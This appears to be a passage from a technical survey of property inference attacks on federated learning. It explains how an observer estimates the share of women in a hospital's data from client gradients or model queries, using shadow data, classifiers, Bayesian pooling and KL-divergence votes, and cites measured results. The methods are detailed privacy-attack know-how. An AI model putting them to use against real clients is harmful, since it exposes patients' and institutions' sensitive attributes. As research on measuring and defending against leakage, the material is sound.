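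Suppose a batch has either 20% or 60% women, and the observer's prior is 0.8 for 20% and 0.2 for 60%. In each of two rounds, the classifier gives both possibilities a probability of 0.5. For 60%, the logarithms of the two rounds' probabilities add up to −1.39, and subtracting log 0.2, which is −1.61, leaves 0.22. For 20%, subtracting log 0.8 from the same sum leaves −1.16. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of four to one, so the observer should be 80% confident that the batch has 60% women. This is higher than the 0.5 from either round because each round separately raised the probability of 60% from 0.2 to 0.5. Without the correction for the prior, the combined probability would have stayed at 0.5.

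Li and colleagues train the classifiers on equal numbers of examples from each group and account for the prior separately, which they found more stable when shadow data are scarce or one group is rare. In their prevalence experiments, the prior was the same for every bin, so subtracting it did not change which bin scored highest.

Melis and colleagues decide whether a client's whole dataset has a property by the simpler rule of averaging the classifier's scores over all rounds. Averaging doesn't accumulate evidence. Ten rounds that each give a probability of 0.6 average to 0.6, whereas Bayes' rule with an even prior gives 0.98. Averaging also gives an uninformative late round the same weight as an informative early one. Kerkouche and colleagues handle this by estimating, for every round, how a summary of the gradient is distributed with and without the property. In their experiments on detecting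 a particular record, the two distributions were well separated early in training and overlapped later, so late rounds automatically counted for less.

### One batch or many

The client in the game reuses one batch, so the attack measures the make-up of that batch, however many rounds the observer watches. Reuse also makes the independence assumption less accurate, because the same patients' peculiarities affect every gradient and each round partly repeats the last. If the model did not change between two rounds, the second gradient would be identical to the first and add no information. The observer in the example above should then stay at 50%, but the rule would still return 80%.

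The combined attack still did better than an attack on any single round on most of the datasets Li and colleagues tried. AUROC might not reveal the overconfidence, because it depends only on how the attack ranks batches. Overconfidence matters more to an observer who wants to know how far to trust an estimate for one hospital.

If the client draws fresh batches instead, the noise in different rounds is closer to independent, but the share of women varies from batch to batch. If 30% of a hospital's patients are women, only 58% of random batches of 16 fall in the 20% to 40% bin. A perfect batch classifier would put the rest in other bins, and multiplying its output probabilities across rounds would soon rule out every bin. With batches of 128, about 99% fall in the right bin, but many more would miss it if the hospital's share were close to the edge of a bin.

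To estimate the hospital's own prevalence $\alpha$, the observer has to allow for this variation. The probability of a gradient is then an average over the possible numbers of women in the batch:

$$P(g \mid \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{k-j}\, P(g \mid j \text{ women in the batch})$$

The observer can avoid calculating this sum by training a classifier on simulated hospitals. It chooses a share for each hospital, builds a shadow batch in which each record has the feature with that probability, and labels the gradient with the hospital's share instead of the batch's. The classifier then learns how much batches from the same hospital vary. Narrower bins also help, because two hospitals in the same wide bin can still produce different gradients.

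If 5% of a hospital's patients are women, 44% of random batches of 16 patients contain none. An observer who reliably detects a woman in one batch knows that the hospital treats women, but finding none in a batch is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

*Fed-Listing* (2026) extends the idea of imaginary clients. Its observer simulates complete federated training runs, choosing the make-up of each client's data, and trains the attack on the resulting updates. The attack infers the mix of training labels at a client, which affects the gradient more directly than a property such as sex does.

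An observer could also classify individual records and count those with the property. *Individual Property Inference Over Collaborative Learning in Deep Feature Space* (2022) proposes an attack on image models that infers whether each record in a batch has a property. The observer could estimate prevalence by correcting the resulting share for false positives and false negatives.

### An observer who influences the model

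Melis and colleagues also tested an active observer, a participant that trains its own copy of the shared model both to perform the agreed task and to recognise the property. It sends the resulting updates like any other client. The shared model gradually learns features that separate records with the property from records without it, so the other clients' gradients also differ more clearly between the two. The participant breaks no rule of the protocol, but its updates serve a different purpose from the one the clients agreed on.

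They tested the active attack with two participants on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs. The shared model classified faces by gender, and the attacker tried to detect photographs of a certain person, which made up half of a single batch. The attack's AUROC rose as the attacker gave more weight to recognising the person. In a plot of the network's last-layer features, that person's photographs also grouped more tightly than under the passive attack. (The paper's formula attaches the weight to the main task, but its plots treat a weight of zero as the passive attack, which only makes sense if the weight applies to the property.) The experiment tested detection, so it doesn't show how much an active attacker would gain when estimating a share.

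*Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a related attack in which a client distorts the shared model's decisions on records with the property to find out whether and when that property appears in the training data. A server can do more, because it can alter the model before sending it out. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, Gomes, Mendes and Vilela have the server modify chosen neurons so that a particular record leaves a recognisable trace in the gradient. Their attack recovers a missing attribute of a record that the server otherwise knows, but does not estimate a proportion. They could detect up to 100% of such changes on both of their datasets, whereas a passive observer changes nothing that a client could detect.

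### What the observer needs

The observer needs to know the loss function, the batch size, and which version of the model the client used to compute its gradient. The server usually sets these details, and any client learns most of them by taking part. Batch size matters because max pooling turns the extra noise of a smaller batch into a systematic shift, since the largest of several numbers tends to be larger when the numbers are noisier. An observer who trained on batches of the wrong size could mistake that shift for a different share of women.

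Feng and colleagues show that the observer does not always need the exact model. In their attack to infer speakers' gender, the observer trained five models of its own, with the same design, learning rate and other settings as the target, and used the gradients from that training as examples. This takes more work than computing shadow gradients on the shared model.

Shadow data are usually the hardest requirement to meet. The observer can draw any number of batches from the same few records, but the extra batches contain no new people. In the earlier example, the means for women and men are half a standard deviation apart along one gradient direction. If the observer estimates these means from 50 women and 50 men, sampling error in the means alone would give its estimate for a hospital with 30% women a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 500 of each, the standard error would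 be about 7 points. More client gradients from the same version of the model wouldn't reduce this error, because the observer would compare them all with the same inaccurate means.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in property inference experiments. With only 100 shadow records, an observer who watched ten rounds did no better than one who watched five, though the attack was still strong. They suggest that this is because gradients vary little late in training, so learning their distribution takes more shadow data, and because adding up the rounds also adds up each classifier's errors.

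Even plentiful shadow data biases the estimate if it differs from the client's data, as in the earlier example of a hospital with older patients. Most experiments avoid this problem. Li and colleagues took the observer's records from the same dataset as the client's, and Melis and colleagues split one dataset between the two participants in their two-party experiments. Their results therefore apply to an observer with well-matched data.

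An observer may be able to tell when the client's women or men differ from those in the shadow data. If they don't, every entry of the average gradient should imply the same share of women, apart from noise. If one entry implies 40% and another 70%, and the gap is too large to be chance, the two groups of patients differ. The observer could then give less weight to entries that also depend on age, for example, but it would need shadow records from patients of different ages to identify them.

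Without suitable records, an observer might try to generate them. Kerkouche and colleagues suggest training a generator against the finished model to produce artificial records, then using these to analyse updates saved during training. *IntraShuffler* mentions past updates as another possible source. Neither source gives the observer everything needed in the hospitals' case. The mortality model never received the patients' sex, so artificial records made from it would include blood counts but not sex. Past updates are useful only if the observer knows the make-up of the data behind them.

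## Measured leakage when one client's gradients are visible

Most experiments on gradient leakage have tested whether an observer can detect a property, and only a few have tested how well it can estimate the share of examples with that property. The early experiments of Melis and colleagues tested detection. They used two participants, so the observer could recover the other participant's batch gradient exactly. Li and colleagues later tested both tasks on the same data, so the two can be compared.

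### Detecting a property in one batch

Melis and colleagues' main test used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They split the photographs evenly between the observer and the client and trained a small convolutional network on them in batches of 32. In half of the client's batches every photograph had the property, and in the other half none did. Across 16 pairings of a task with a property, the attack's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.0.

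The property labels were almost unrelated to the task labels, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even so, when the network learned to recognise gender, the attack perfectly separated batches of people labelled as Black from other batches. Its lowest score was 0.91, for detecting people labelled as Asian while the network learned to recognise eyewear.

Detection is easy when either all or none of the records in a batch have the property. Even if half of a client's records have it, a random batch of 32 will consist entirely of such records only about once in four billion draws. Testing on all-or-none batches is therefore realistic for a client whose records are all alike, such as a phone with one owner, but not for a hospital that treats both women and men.

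Melis and colleagues also tested mixed batches, in which only some examples had the property. They looked for five people in FaceScrub, the set of celebrity photographs, and for ten prolific reviewers in a set of Yelp reviews. The attack had to distinguish batches in which 10% to 90% of the examples had the property from batches in which none did. When half of the photographs showed the person, the AUROC was above 0.8 for three of the five people. For all ten reviewers, a share of 30% was enough for an AUROC above 0.95, probably because an author's characteristic words leave non-zero rows in the embedding gradient. The attack did not estimate the share of examples with the property.

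Two further tests tracked a property over time. In the first, a network learned to identify young adults in photographs from Flickr albums, and the observer tried to detect when the client was training on pictures in which everyone was the same gender. The client used such pictures only between iterations 500 and 1,500 of 2,500, and the attack's scores visibly rose and fell with them on a plot. In the second, two people from FaceScrub took turns appearing in the client's photographs for 500 iterations at a time. The classifier for each person gave its highest scores when that person appeared, and the scores for a third person, who never appeared, stayed low throughout. The property appeared and disappeared abruptly in both tests, whereas a hospital's intake usually changes more gradually, which would be harder to date.

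The leakage does not depend on the model memorising its data. In a test with 1,412 student reviews, the attack inferred the author's gender with an AUROC of 0.98 after a sentiment classifier had trained for only two passes through the data. The classifier's accuracy on unseen reviews was high and still improving, so it was learning patterns that generalise.

### Detection and estimation on the same data

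Li and colleagues used five public datasets, with 1,000 shadow records in each experiment. For detection, all 16 records in a batch shared the property. To estimate the share of records with the property, the attack sorted batches of 128 into the six bins described earlier, which range from none to more than 80%. The table gives the AUROC after combining several rounds. Where there are more than two possible answers, the AUROC is averaged over them.

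| Data | What the model predicts | Property | Correlation | Detection, batch of 16 | Six bins, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: 1994 census records | Income above $50,000 | Sex | −0.20 | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| Health: patient records | Charlson index above zero | Sex | −0.11 | 0.829 | 0.781 |
| CREMA-D: acted speech | Emotion | Speaker's gender | −0.01 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| CelebA: face photographs | Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.952 |
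| UTKFace: face photographs | Age group | Ethnicity | −0.18 | 0.917 | 0.766 |

On every dataset, the attack scores lower at estimating a share than at detection, even though the estimation batches held eight times as many records.

A weak correlation between the sensitive feature and the task gave little protection here either. In the speech data the correlation was close to zero, yet detection reached 0.90. A strong correlation probably helps the observer, since CelebA has by far the strongest correlation and also the highest scores for both tasks. The correlation for UTKFace is hard to interpret because its four ethnic groups have no natural order, so the value depends on how the dataset numbers them.

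The Health dataset is the closest match to the hospital example, because its model estimates patients' health risks from their medical records. Li and colleagues removed sex from the model's inputs, but they also ran the attack with it left in. On Health, the AUROC was 0.829 without sex and 0.812 with it. On Adult, it was 0.992 without sex and 0.999 with it. Deleting the column therefore gives hospitals almost no protection against this attack.

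The scores on Health may be low because the dataset records the sex of 18.9% of patients as "unknown". Li and colleagues suggest that nothing else in these patients' records is related to that value. A hospital with complete records might leak more.

AUROC can also obscure how few positive cases an attack detects when false alarms must be rare. With sex left in the data and the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the attack detected 98% of positive cases on Adult but only 16% on Health.

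### From AUROC to percentage points

The AUROC of 0.885 for six bins is an average of one score per bin. In the usual version of this average, a bin's score is the probability that the attack rates a random batch from that bin as likelier to belong there than a random batch from the other bins. An average of 0.885 therefore does not mean that the attack picks the right bin 88.5% of the time, or that the estimated share is off by 11.5 percentage points. Confusing 10% with 30% counts the same as confusing 10% with 90%. Li and colleagues report four measures of success, but none is an error in percentage points.

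AUROC can be roughly converted into the size of the attack's error by assuming that the attack estimates each batch's share with normally distributed error, that this error is the same size at every share, and that the six bins are equally common. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points then gives an average AUROC of about 0.92, 20 points gives 0.83, and 30 points gives 0.76. By this conversion, the attack's error was about 7 points on CelebA, 14 on Adult, and 27 to 30 on the other three datasets.

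The detection results provide a check on these figures. On Adult, an AUROC of 0.992 from 16 records implies that women's and men's gradients are about 0.85 standard deviations apart. By the earlier noise formula, that gap would produce an error of about 10 points in a batch of 128. The same calculation gives 8 points for CelebA and 20 for CREMA-D. The six-bin attack therefore did about as well as predicted on CelebA and somewhat worse on Adult and CREMA-D.

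Whether such an error is small depends on what the observer already knows. In these experiments the shares ranged widely, so an observer who ignored the gradients and always answered 42%, the average share, would be off by about 32 points. Combining that knowledge with a reading that has a 30-point error would reduce the error to about 22 points. But if hospitals' shares of women typically differed from 50% by only 5 points, an observer who guessed 50% for every hospital would have an error of 5 points, and the same reading would reduce it only to 4.9. Even a reading as accurate as the one on Adult would reduce it only to 4.7. The attack is a greater threat to properties that vary widely between hospitals, such as the share of uninsured patients.

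These errors apply to one batch that the client used repeatedly. If the client drew fresh batches, and each gave an independent estimate with a 30-point error, 50 of them would reduce the error for the hospital's whole dataset to about 4 points. Neither Li and colleagues nor Melis and colleagues tested this. The 4-point figure also assumes that the observer's shadow data match the client's, as they did in these experiments.

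### What strengthens or weakens the attack

The attacks of Li and colleagues worked better with larger batches, because larger batches average out other differences between the people in them. On the Adult dataset, combining gradients from several rounds helped detection most with batches of four. With larger batches, a single gradient was nearly enough.

Small batches also make narrow bins hard to tell apart even without noise, because a batch can only contain whole records. One record is 6.25% of a batch of 16, so the experiment has to round a 3% share to zero records or one. In a batch of 128, one record is 0.8%.

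Larger batches instead make it harder to detect a fixed number of records. Melis and colleagues measured this for single records rather than for a property, by checking whether every word of a known review had a non-zero row in the embedding gradient. This test never misses a review that is present, but a larger batch contains more words, so more absent reviews pass by chance. The share of the attack's positive answers that were correct fell from 92% with batches of 32 reviews to 62% with batches of 512. On location data, it fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000.

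*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) tested attacks that infer a missing attribute of individual records from the model a client returns after local training. Larger batches weakened these attacks slightly, possibly because the client took fewer steps per pass over its data and so returned a model that fit the data less closely.

An attack on a single round can weaken as training goes on, though Mo and colleagues found little change after the early passes. A client that joins late may therefore reveal less in each round, but an observer who saves every gradient can still gain from later rounds. In the experiment with student reviews, the attack kept improving as the observer collected more updates.

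The attack needs little shadow data for detection. On Adult, it reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 shadow records and batches of 16. Li and colleagues varied the amount of shadow data only for detection. The earlier calculation with 50 women and 50 men suggests that 100 records would probably be much less adequate for estimating a share.

They also widened the networks and found slightly stronger attacks, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The original networks were small. Those for Adult and Health had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and the image networks used photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Results from widening such networks are weak evidence about models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

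### Speech models with hundreds of millions of parameters

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tested three speech recognisers pretrained on large collections of recordings: Wav2Vec2 (95 million parameters), HuBERT (300 million) and Whisper (244 million). Each simulated client fine-tuned a model on one recording of one person and sent back the new weights. The attack therefore detected an attribute of that speaker rather than estimating how common the attribute was in a client's data.

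The observer uses a simpler method than a random forest. For each block of parameters, it records the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, which reduces Whisper's 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers. The observer then fine-tunes the same model on public recordings of people whose attributes it knows, averages the resulting numbers for each group, and assigns the client to the group whose average is closest to the client's numbers. The table shows how often the assignment was correct, compared with half the time for guessing.

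| What the attack had to tell apart | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native English speaker | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| With or without dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |

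The weak result for gender is the most surprising, because gender is easy to hear in a voice and Feng and colleagues could infer it far more reliably from the gradients of their emotion models. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the models' original training data already included many men and women, whereas Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had been trained mainly on native English speakers. An unfamiliar accent produces large errors, which cause large and distinctive changes in the weights. This fits the account of a gradient as a product of errors and input features.

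The attack on Wav2Vec2 could initially tell ten accents apart with at least 90% accuracy for each. To test the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the shared model on 137 recordings from other speakers with those accents, and the accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent. For five accents missing from those recordings, including Japanese and Polish, the attack still correctly identified 79% to 100% of the speakers, with only six example recordings of each accent to learn from.

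This explanation does not obviously account for the age results. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT were trained on recordings of adults, presumably from both age groups, yet the attack told the groups apart almost perfectly. Al-Ali and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test for age, so it's unclear whether more varied training data would hide age too.

The samples were also small. The gender test had 50 speakers, so 64% means 32 correct answers, and the age test had 70 speakers, all men. Everyone read the same sentence in the gender, age and accent tests, which removes differences in wording that would complicate the task on real phones. On the other hand, the attack reduced each block to four numbers, which discards most of the information about which weights changed, so a better attack might still recover gender.

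Speech models that use better encodings may leak more. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of encoding speech for an emotion classifier. Encodings that a neural network had learned from large amounts of audio gave the most accurate emotion recognition and also the most accurate inference of gender. Li and colleagues used an older, hand-designed encoding in their speech experiments, so their results may understate what a more modern system would reveal.

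### Fine-tuned language and image models

Large models are often fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new weights, called an adapter. If clients in a federated system fine-tuned a model this way, they would need to exchange only adapters, so it matters how much an adapter reveals about its training data.

*W2T* (2026) tested this on finished adapters outside federated learning. Each adapter was trained on a subset of data chosen for certain attributes, such as facial features, traits of bird species or emotions expressed in text. A linear classifier tried to predict those attributes from the adapter's weights alone. For faces and birds, even several simple representations of the weights gave useful predictions. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tries to identify the general domain of an adapter's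 training data and can match adapters trained on the same dataset almost perfectly. Neither paper's results measure what share of the training records had a given property.

In a setting closer to the hospital example, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, infer dataset-level properties, such as patient demographics, from language models fine-tuned on medical conversations. But their attacks use the models' generated text, so they don't show how precisely a gradient from a model of that size would reveal the same properties.

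## Gradients compared with queries to the finished model

Many people who never see a gradient, such as doctors at a hospital that buys access to the mortality predictor, can still query the finished model. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) showed in *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that such queries can be enough to learn how common a property was in the training data. They also called the gradient setting of Melis and colleagues "arguably easier from the attacker point of view", because a gradient comes from one small batch while a finished model reflects the whole dataset. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that gradients may reveal more than a model's parameters do. Neither paper runs both kinds of attack on the same client to test this.

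### A classifier on a fixed set of queries

Zhang and colleagues imagine two hospitals that train a model on their pooled data inside a secure system, so that each sees only the finished model's outputs. One of them wants to know whether the other treats more women or more men. A single prediction reveals almost nothing about this, so the attack combines many predictions.

The observer first chooses up to 1,000 records to use as queries. It then trains 100 shadow models, which imitate the target model, on data whose make-up it controls. Half are trained on data with 33% women and half on data with 67%, and the observer adds its own records to each training set, as it does for the real model. It sends the same queries to every shadow model and joins each model's output probabilities into one list. With two possible outcomes and 1,000 queries, the list has 2,000 numbers. The observer trains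 a small classifier to predict from a list whether the model's training data had 33% or 67% women, then applies it to the real model's list.

On the Health dataset, with a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital, the attack identified the other party's majority sex 73% of the time. Removing sex from the data lowered this only to 69%. The attack can also roughly estimate a share. On census records without the column for sex, it identified the correct option among 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in 44% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

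If a model generates text, an observer can use a simpler attack: prompt it many times and count how often the property appears in its output. Huang and colleagues found this very effective when training covered whole conversations, or when both the questions and the answers reflected the property. When training covered only the answers and the property appeared mainly in the questions, a shadow-model attack based on word frequencies worked particularly well. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes the same two kinds of attack. Counting outputs needs no shadow models, and with 1,000 generated patients the sampling error is below two percentage points. But the estimate is biased if the model does not generate women and men in the same proportions as its training data.

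### The KL-divergence attack

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, developed a stronger query attack. It compares the target's predictions directly with those of shadow models, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a shadow model $N$, the target $M$ and a set of queries $X$, the average divergence is

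$$D(N \,\|\, M) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{c} N(x)_c \log \frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}$$

where $N(x)_c$ is the probability that $N$ gives to outcome $c$ for record $x$. It is zero when the two models agree on every query.

Suppose the observer wants to know whether 50% or 20% of the training records were women. It trains 50 shadow models for each candidate and takes half of its queries from data with each share. It then considers pairs made of one model $N$ from the 50% group and one model $P$ from the 20% group, and calculates

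$$\lambda = D(N \,\|\, M) - D(P \,\|\, M)$$

A positive $\lambda$ counts as a vote for 20%, because the target's predictions are closer to $P$'s. For example, suppose the target gives a patient a 30% risk of death, $N$ gives 32% and $P$ gives 40%. The divergences are about 0.001 for $N$ and 0.023 for $P$, so the pair's vote on this query is for 50%. The attack uses a random 80% of the 2,500 possible pairs, puts their differences on a common scale and counts their votes.

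The vote limits the influence of unusual shadow models. Adding up $\lambda$ over all pairs instead would be the same as comparing the average divergence of each group, so a few unusual models could decide the result.

### How many records an attack is worth

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these attacks, because 50% is much easier to tell from 100% than from 52%. Suri and Evans therefore translate accuracy into a number of records, $n_{\text{leaked}}$. The idea is to ask how many records, drawn directly from the distribution behind the training data, would inform an observer equally well. For two candidate shares, a lower one $\alpha_{\text{low}}$ and a higher one $\alpha_{\text{high}}$, they prove that no test on $n$ such records can be more accurate than

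$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - r^n}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{low}}}{\alpha_{\text{high}}},\; \frac{1-\alpha_{\text{high}}}{1-\alpha_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

Setting this equal to the attack's accuracy $\omega$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log r}$$

On Census19, a recent set of US census records, the KL attack distinguished models trained on 50% women from models trained on 20% women with 89.8% accuracy. The numerator is $\log(4 \times 0.898 \times 0.102) = \log 0.366 = -1.004$. The larger of the two ratios, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, gives $r = 0.625$, so the denominator is $\log 0.625 = -0.470$. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives about 2.1 records.

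This figure understates the leak. The formula uses a loose upper limit on what $n$ records can reveal, so it gives only the minimum number that could match the attack. An observer who looked at the sex of two real records and used the best possible rule would be right only 69.5% of the time, and would need 16 records to reach 89.8%.

For attacks that estimate a share directly, Suri and Evans use $n_{\text{leaked}} = \alpha(1-\alpha)/\omega$, where $\omega$ is now the squared error. This version is exact because $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$ is the variance of a share estimated from $n$ random records. With access to all of a model's parameters, their attacks estimated the share of women in census data as accurately as 8.8 random records would, and the share of girls and women in a set of hand X-rays as accurately as 269 would. If the true share is 50%, the errors are about 17 and 3 percentage points.

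### Results across datasets

Suri and colleagues compared the KL attack with the best earlier full-parameter attack, a classifier that takes the finished model's weights as input. The table gives each attack's accuracy in distinguishing a 50% share from a 20% share, with $n_{\text{leaked}}$ in brackets.

| Data | What the model predicts | Property | Queries only | Full parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
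| Census19 | Income | Sex | 89.8% (2.1) | 78.6% (0.8) |
| Texas-100X: hospital patients | Surgical procedure | Sex | 89.3% (2.0) | 50.0% (below 0.1) |
| CelebA: face photographs | Smiling | Sex | 89.6% (2.1) | 57.6% (below 0.1) |
| CelebA | Open mouth | High cheekbones | 84.6% (1.4) | 95.8% (3.9) |
| CelebA | Open mouth | Wavy hair | 56.8% (below 0.1) | 92.0% (2.6) |
| RSNA Bone Age: hand X-rays | Age above 11 | Sex | 99.9% (20.1) | 99.4% (7.9) |

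The leak ranges from almost nothing to 20 records, except in a test on a citation network, where the attack inferred the average number of links per paper and the leak reached 58.5. Suri and colleagues could not predict which datasets would leak most. The correlation between the property and the task predicted the leak poorly, although the weakest query result was for wavy hair, which is almost uncorrelated with an open mouth.

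Results on the hospital data depended heavily on the attack. Earlier query attacks and the full-parameter attack did no better than guessing, and the paper's discussion describes the dataset as carrying virtually no risk. But the KL attack was right 78% to 89% of the time on the same data, depending on whether the property was ethnicity, race or sex.

Much of this leakage remains when a service returns only its decisions and not their probabilities. The attack then treats each decision as a probability of 0.99. Averaged over a range of candidate shares, the attack's accuracy for sex fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on Census19 and from 85.3% to 77.8% on CelebA. Sending ten slightly altered copies of each query recovered some of the loss.

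A wrong guess about the type of model can reduce the attack's accuracy more. Against a two-layer neural network on Census19, the attack averaged 82.5% accuracy with shadow models of the same type, 69.7% with random forests and 56.6% with linear models. On CelebA, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the observer built its shadow models on a ready-made face-recognition network but the target was trained from scratch. Outsiders face this problem, but a hospital in the federation does not, because it trains the model itself and so knows its design.

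### Why gradients should reveal more

The server receives a separate gradient from each client, whereas the finished model reflects all the clients' data combined. Suppose there are 21 hospitals of equal size, women make up 50% of patients at 20 of them, and an observer wants to know whether the share at the last is 50% or 20%. The share in the pooled data is then either 50% or 48.6%. To tell these apart with 89.8% accuracy, a query attack would need an $n_{\text{leaked}}$ of about 36, compared with the 2.1 it reached on Census19. The observer would also need to know the other hospitals' shares, and even then could not tell which hospital caused a low result.

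Zhang and colleagues saw the signal weaken somewhat even with two parties. They added an artificial attribute to the Health data that was correlated with both the inputs and the outcome. Against a neural network, their attack was right 92% of the time when the model was trained only on the target's data and 79% when it was also trained on the observer's data. When they removed the attribute before training, both figures were 95%. They expect the signal to weaken further with more parties.

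Another reason is that the best rule for predicting risk can be the same at every hospital, so the finished model's outputs need not depend on $\alpha$ even when the gradients do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on neural networks, query attacks were about as accurate as guessing when the artificial attribute was related to some inputs but not to the outcome. Gradient attacks have succeeded even on properties almost uncorrelated with the task. The result for wavy hair is consistent with this, because the property could be inferred from the weights but hardly at all from the outputs.

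Labelled examples also take less computation to make for a gradient attack than for a query attack. Each example in a query attack is a trained model, while each example in a gradient attack takes one backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient, over one batch of shadow data. Suppose each shadow model trains for 20 passes over 3,200 records. The 100 models of the KL attack then require gradients for 6.4 million records, while 1,000 labelled batches of 128 require 128,000, which is 50 times less work. An observer who trains a new classifier for each of 50 rounds loses this advantage.

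Newer methods narrow the difference in computing time. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) builds many shadow models out of shared parts, which cut the time for a query attack on census data from 12.8 hours to 0.9 with almost the same accuracy. For race, the attack could tell a share of 5% from 15% with about 84% accuracy. For sex, its accuracy in telling 30% from 50% was only about 52%, little better than guessing.

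Gradients arrive over many rounds, each computed at a different version of the model, and the observer can combine them. Someone with query access usually sees only one version, but if they see two, the difference can reveal something about the data added in between. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with one honest party, then retrained it after a second had joined. By comparing the two models' outputs, the observer identified which sex was the majority in the second party's data 63% to 87% of the time, even though sex had been removed from the data. The last party to join is therefore more exposed than those already taking part.

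### What information theory guarantees

There is a general argument that the complete exchange of updates must be at least as informative as the finished model. Let $A$ be the share of women at one hospital. Let $T$ be the full record of training, meaning every client's updates and every version of the shared model. Let $M$ be the finished model and $O$ its answers to any set of queries. The server calculates $M$ from what is in $T$, and the answers depend only on $M$ and the queries. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, holds that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from, so

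$$I(A; O) \le I(A; M) \le I(A; T)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Li and colleagues use the same theorem to study defences, since adding random noise to a gradient cannot make it reveal more than the original.

A server that has kept the updates also has the finished model and can run the KL attack on it. Under FedAvg, it can do better by running the attack on the model each hospital returns, before averaging it with the others.

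The guarantee has conditions:

- The observer must have the complete record. An eavesdropper who catches five rounds out of fifty may miss batches that still shaped the finished model.
- The hospital's data must reach the model only through the recorded updates. If a hospital later fine-tunes its own copy on its patients and lets outsiders query that copy, the answers could reveal more than the updates did.
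- Both observers need the same background knowledge. A server with no shadow data may learn less than a competitor with plenty of patient records and a login.

Li and colleagues' experiments do not meet the second condition, because the gradient the observer sees never updates the model. The finished model could therefore contain more information about the whole dataset than the observed gradients.

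Even when its conditions hold, the theorem allows the two sides to be equal, so it doesn't imply the advantage is large. It also concerns the information present, which an actual attack may fail to extract.

### More access does not guarantee a better attack

The same inequality applies to full-parameter access. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the model's answers, so the best full-parameter attack should never lose to a query attack. But the KL attack won 10 of the 12 tests that Suri and colleagues ran at these shares, often by a wide margin. They explain that a classifier using weights as input has to learn which patterns matter among a very large number of parameters, whereas the KL attack only compares predictions.

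Zhang and colleagues had a similar result in one test on census data with an artificial attribute, where their attack on a neural network was right 90% of the time from the outputs and 54% from the weights. Attacks on the weights are harder partly because the neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does, so two equivalent models can have very different lists of weights. The full-parameter attack that Suri and colleagues tested treats all orderings of the neurons alike, but its classifier still needs many example models. To supply them, Suri and Evans trained 800 models for each candidate share.

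Gradient attacks avoid the problem of neuron order because the observer calculates its shadow gradients at the same weights as the client, so each entry corresponds to the same weight in both. They share the problem of size, which is why observers reduce gradients to fewer entries before classifying them. A gradient classifier could therefore do worse than a good query attack.

The results are harder to predict when the attacker sees gradients from only some layers. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) tested the attack of Melis and colleagues with the other layers' gradients hidden from its classifier. The classifier's accuracy varied widely between training runs of the same model.

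Strict testing can also change which attack ranks higher. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), a shorter version of their paper, Suri and Evans re-examined a full-parameter attack by Ganju and colleagues, who had reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing models trained on census data with 38% women from models trained on data with 65%. Suri and Evans reproduced this result in the original set-up, but accuracy fell to 62.1% when they ensured that the observer and the target shared no records and kept the dataset size and the mix of training labels constant. A simple query test that only checked the model's accuracy on chosen data reached 62.7%.

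An observer who starts watching late in training may also learn more from the finished model than from the gradients. A record that the model fits perfectly has no error, so its gradient is zero. Late gradients could therefore reveal nothing about such a record, while the finished model's answers may still reflect it. This does not contradict the inequality, because any record that helped to shape the model must have produced a gradient earlier. To get the full advantage of gradients, an observer has to collect them from the start.

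### The missing comparison

*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* comes closest to a direct test, comparing the two kinds of access on the same clients, data and attribute. Both attacks infer the attribute for each record rather than estimate how common it is. The observer knows everything else about the record, including the value the model should predict. The gradient attack looks for the values of the missing attribute that would produce an update most like the one the client sent. The other attack queries the model with each possible value and keeps the one that gives the most accurate prediction, so it needs only the model's outputs.

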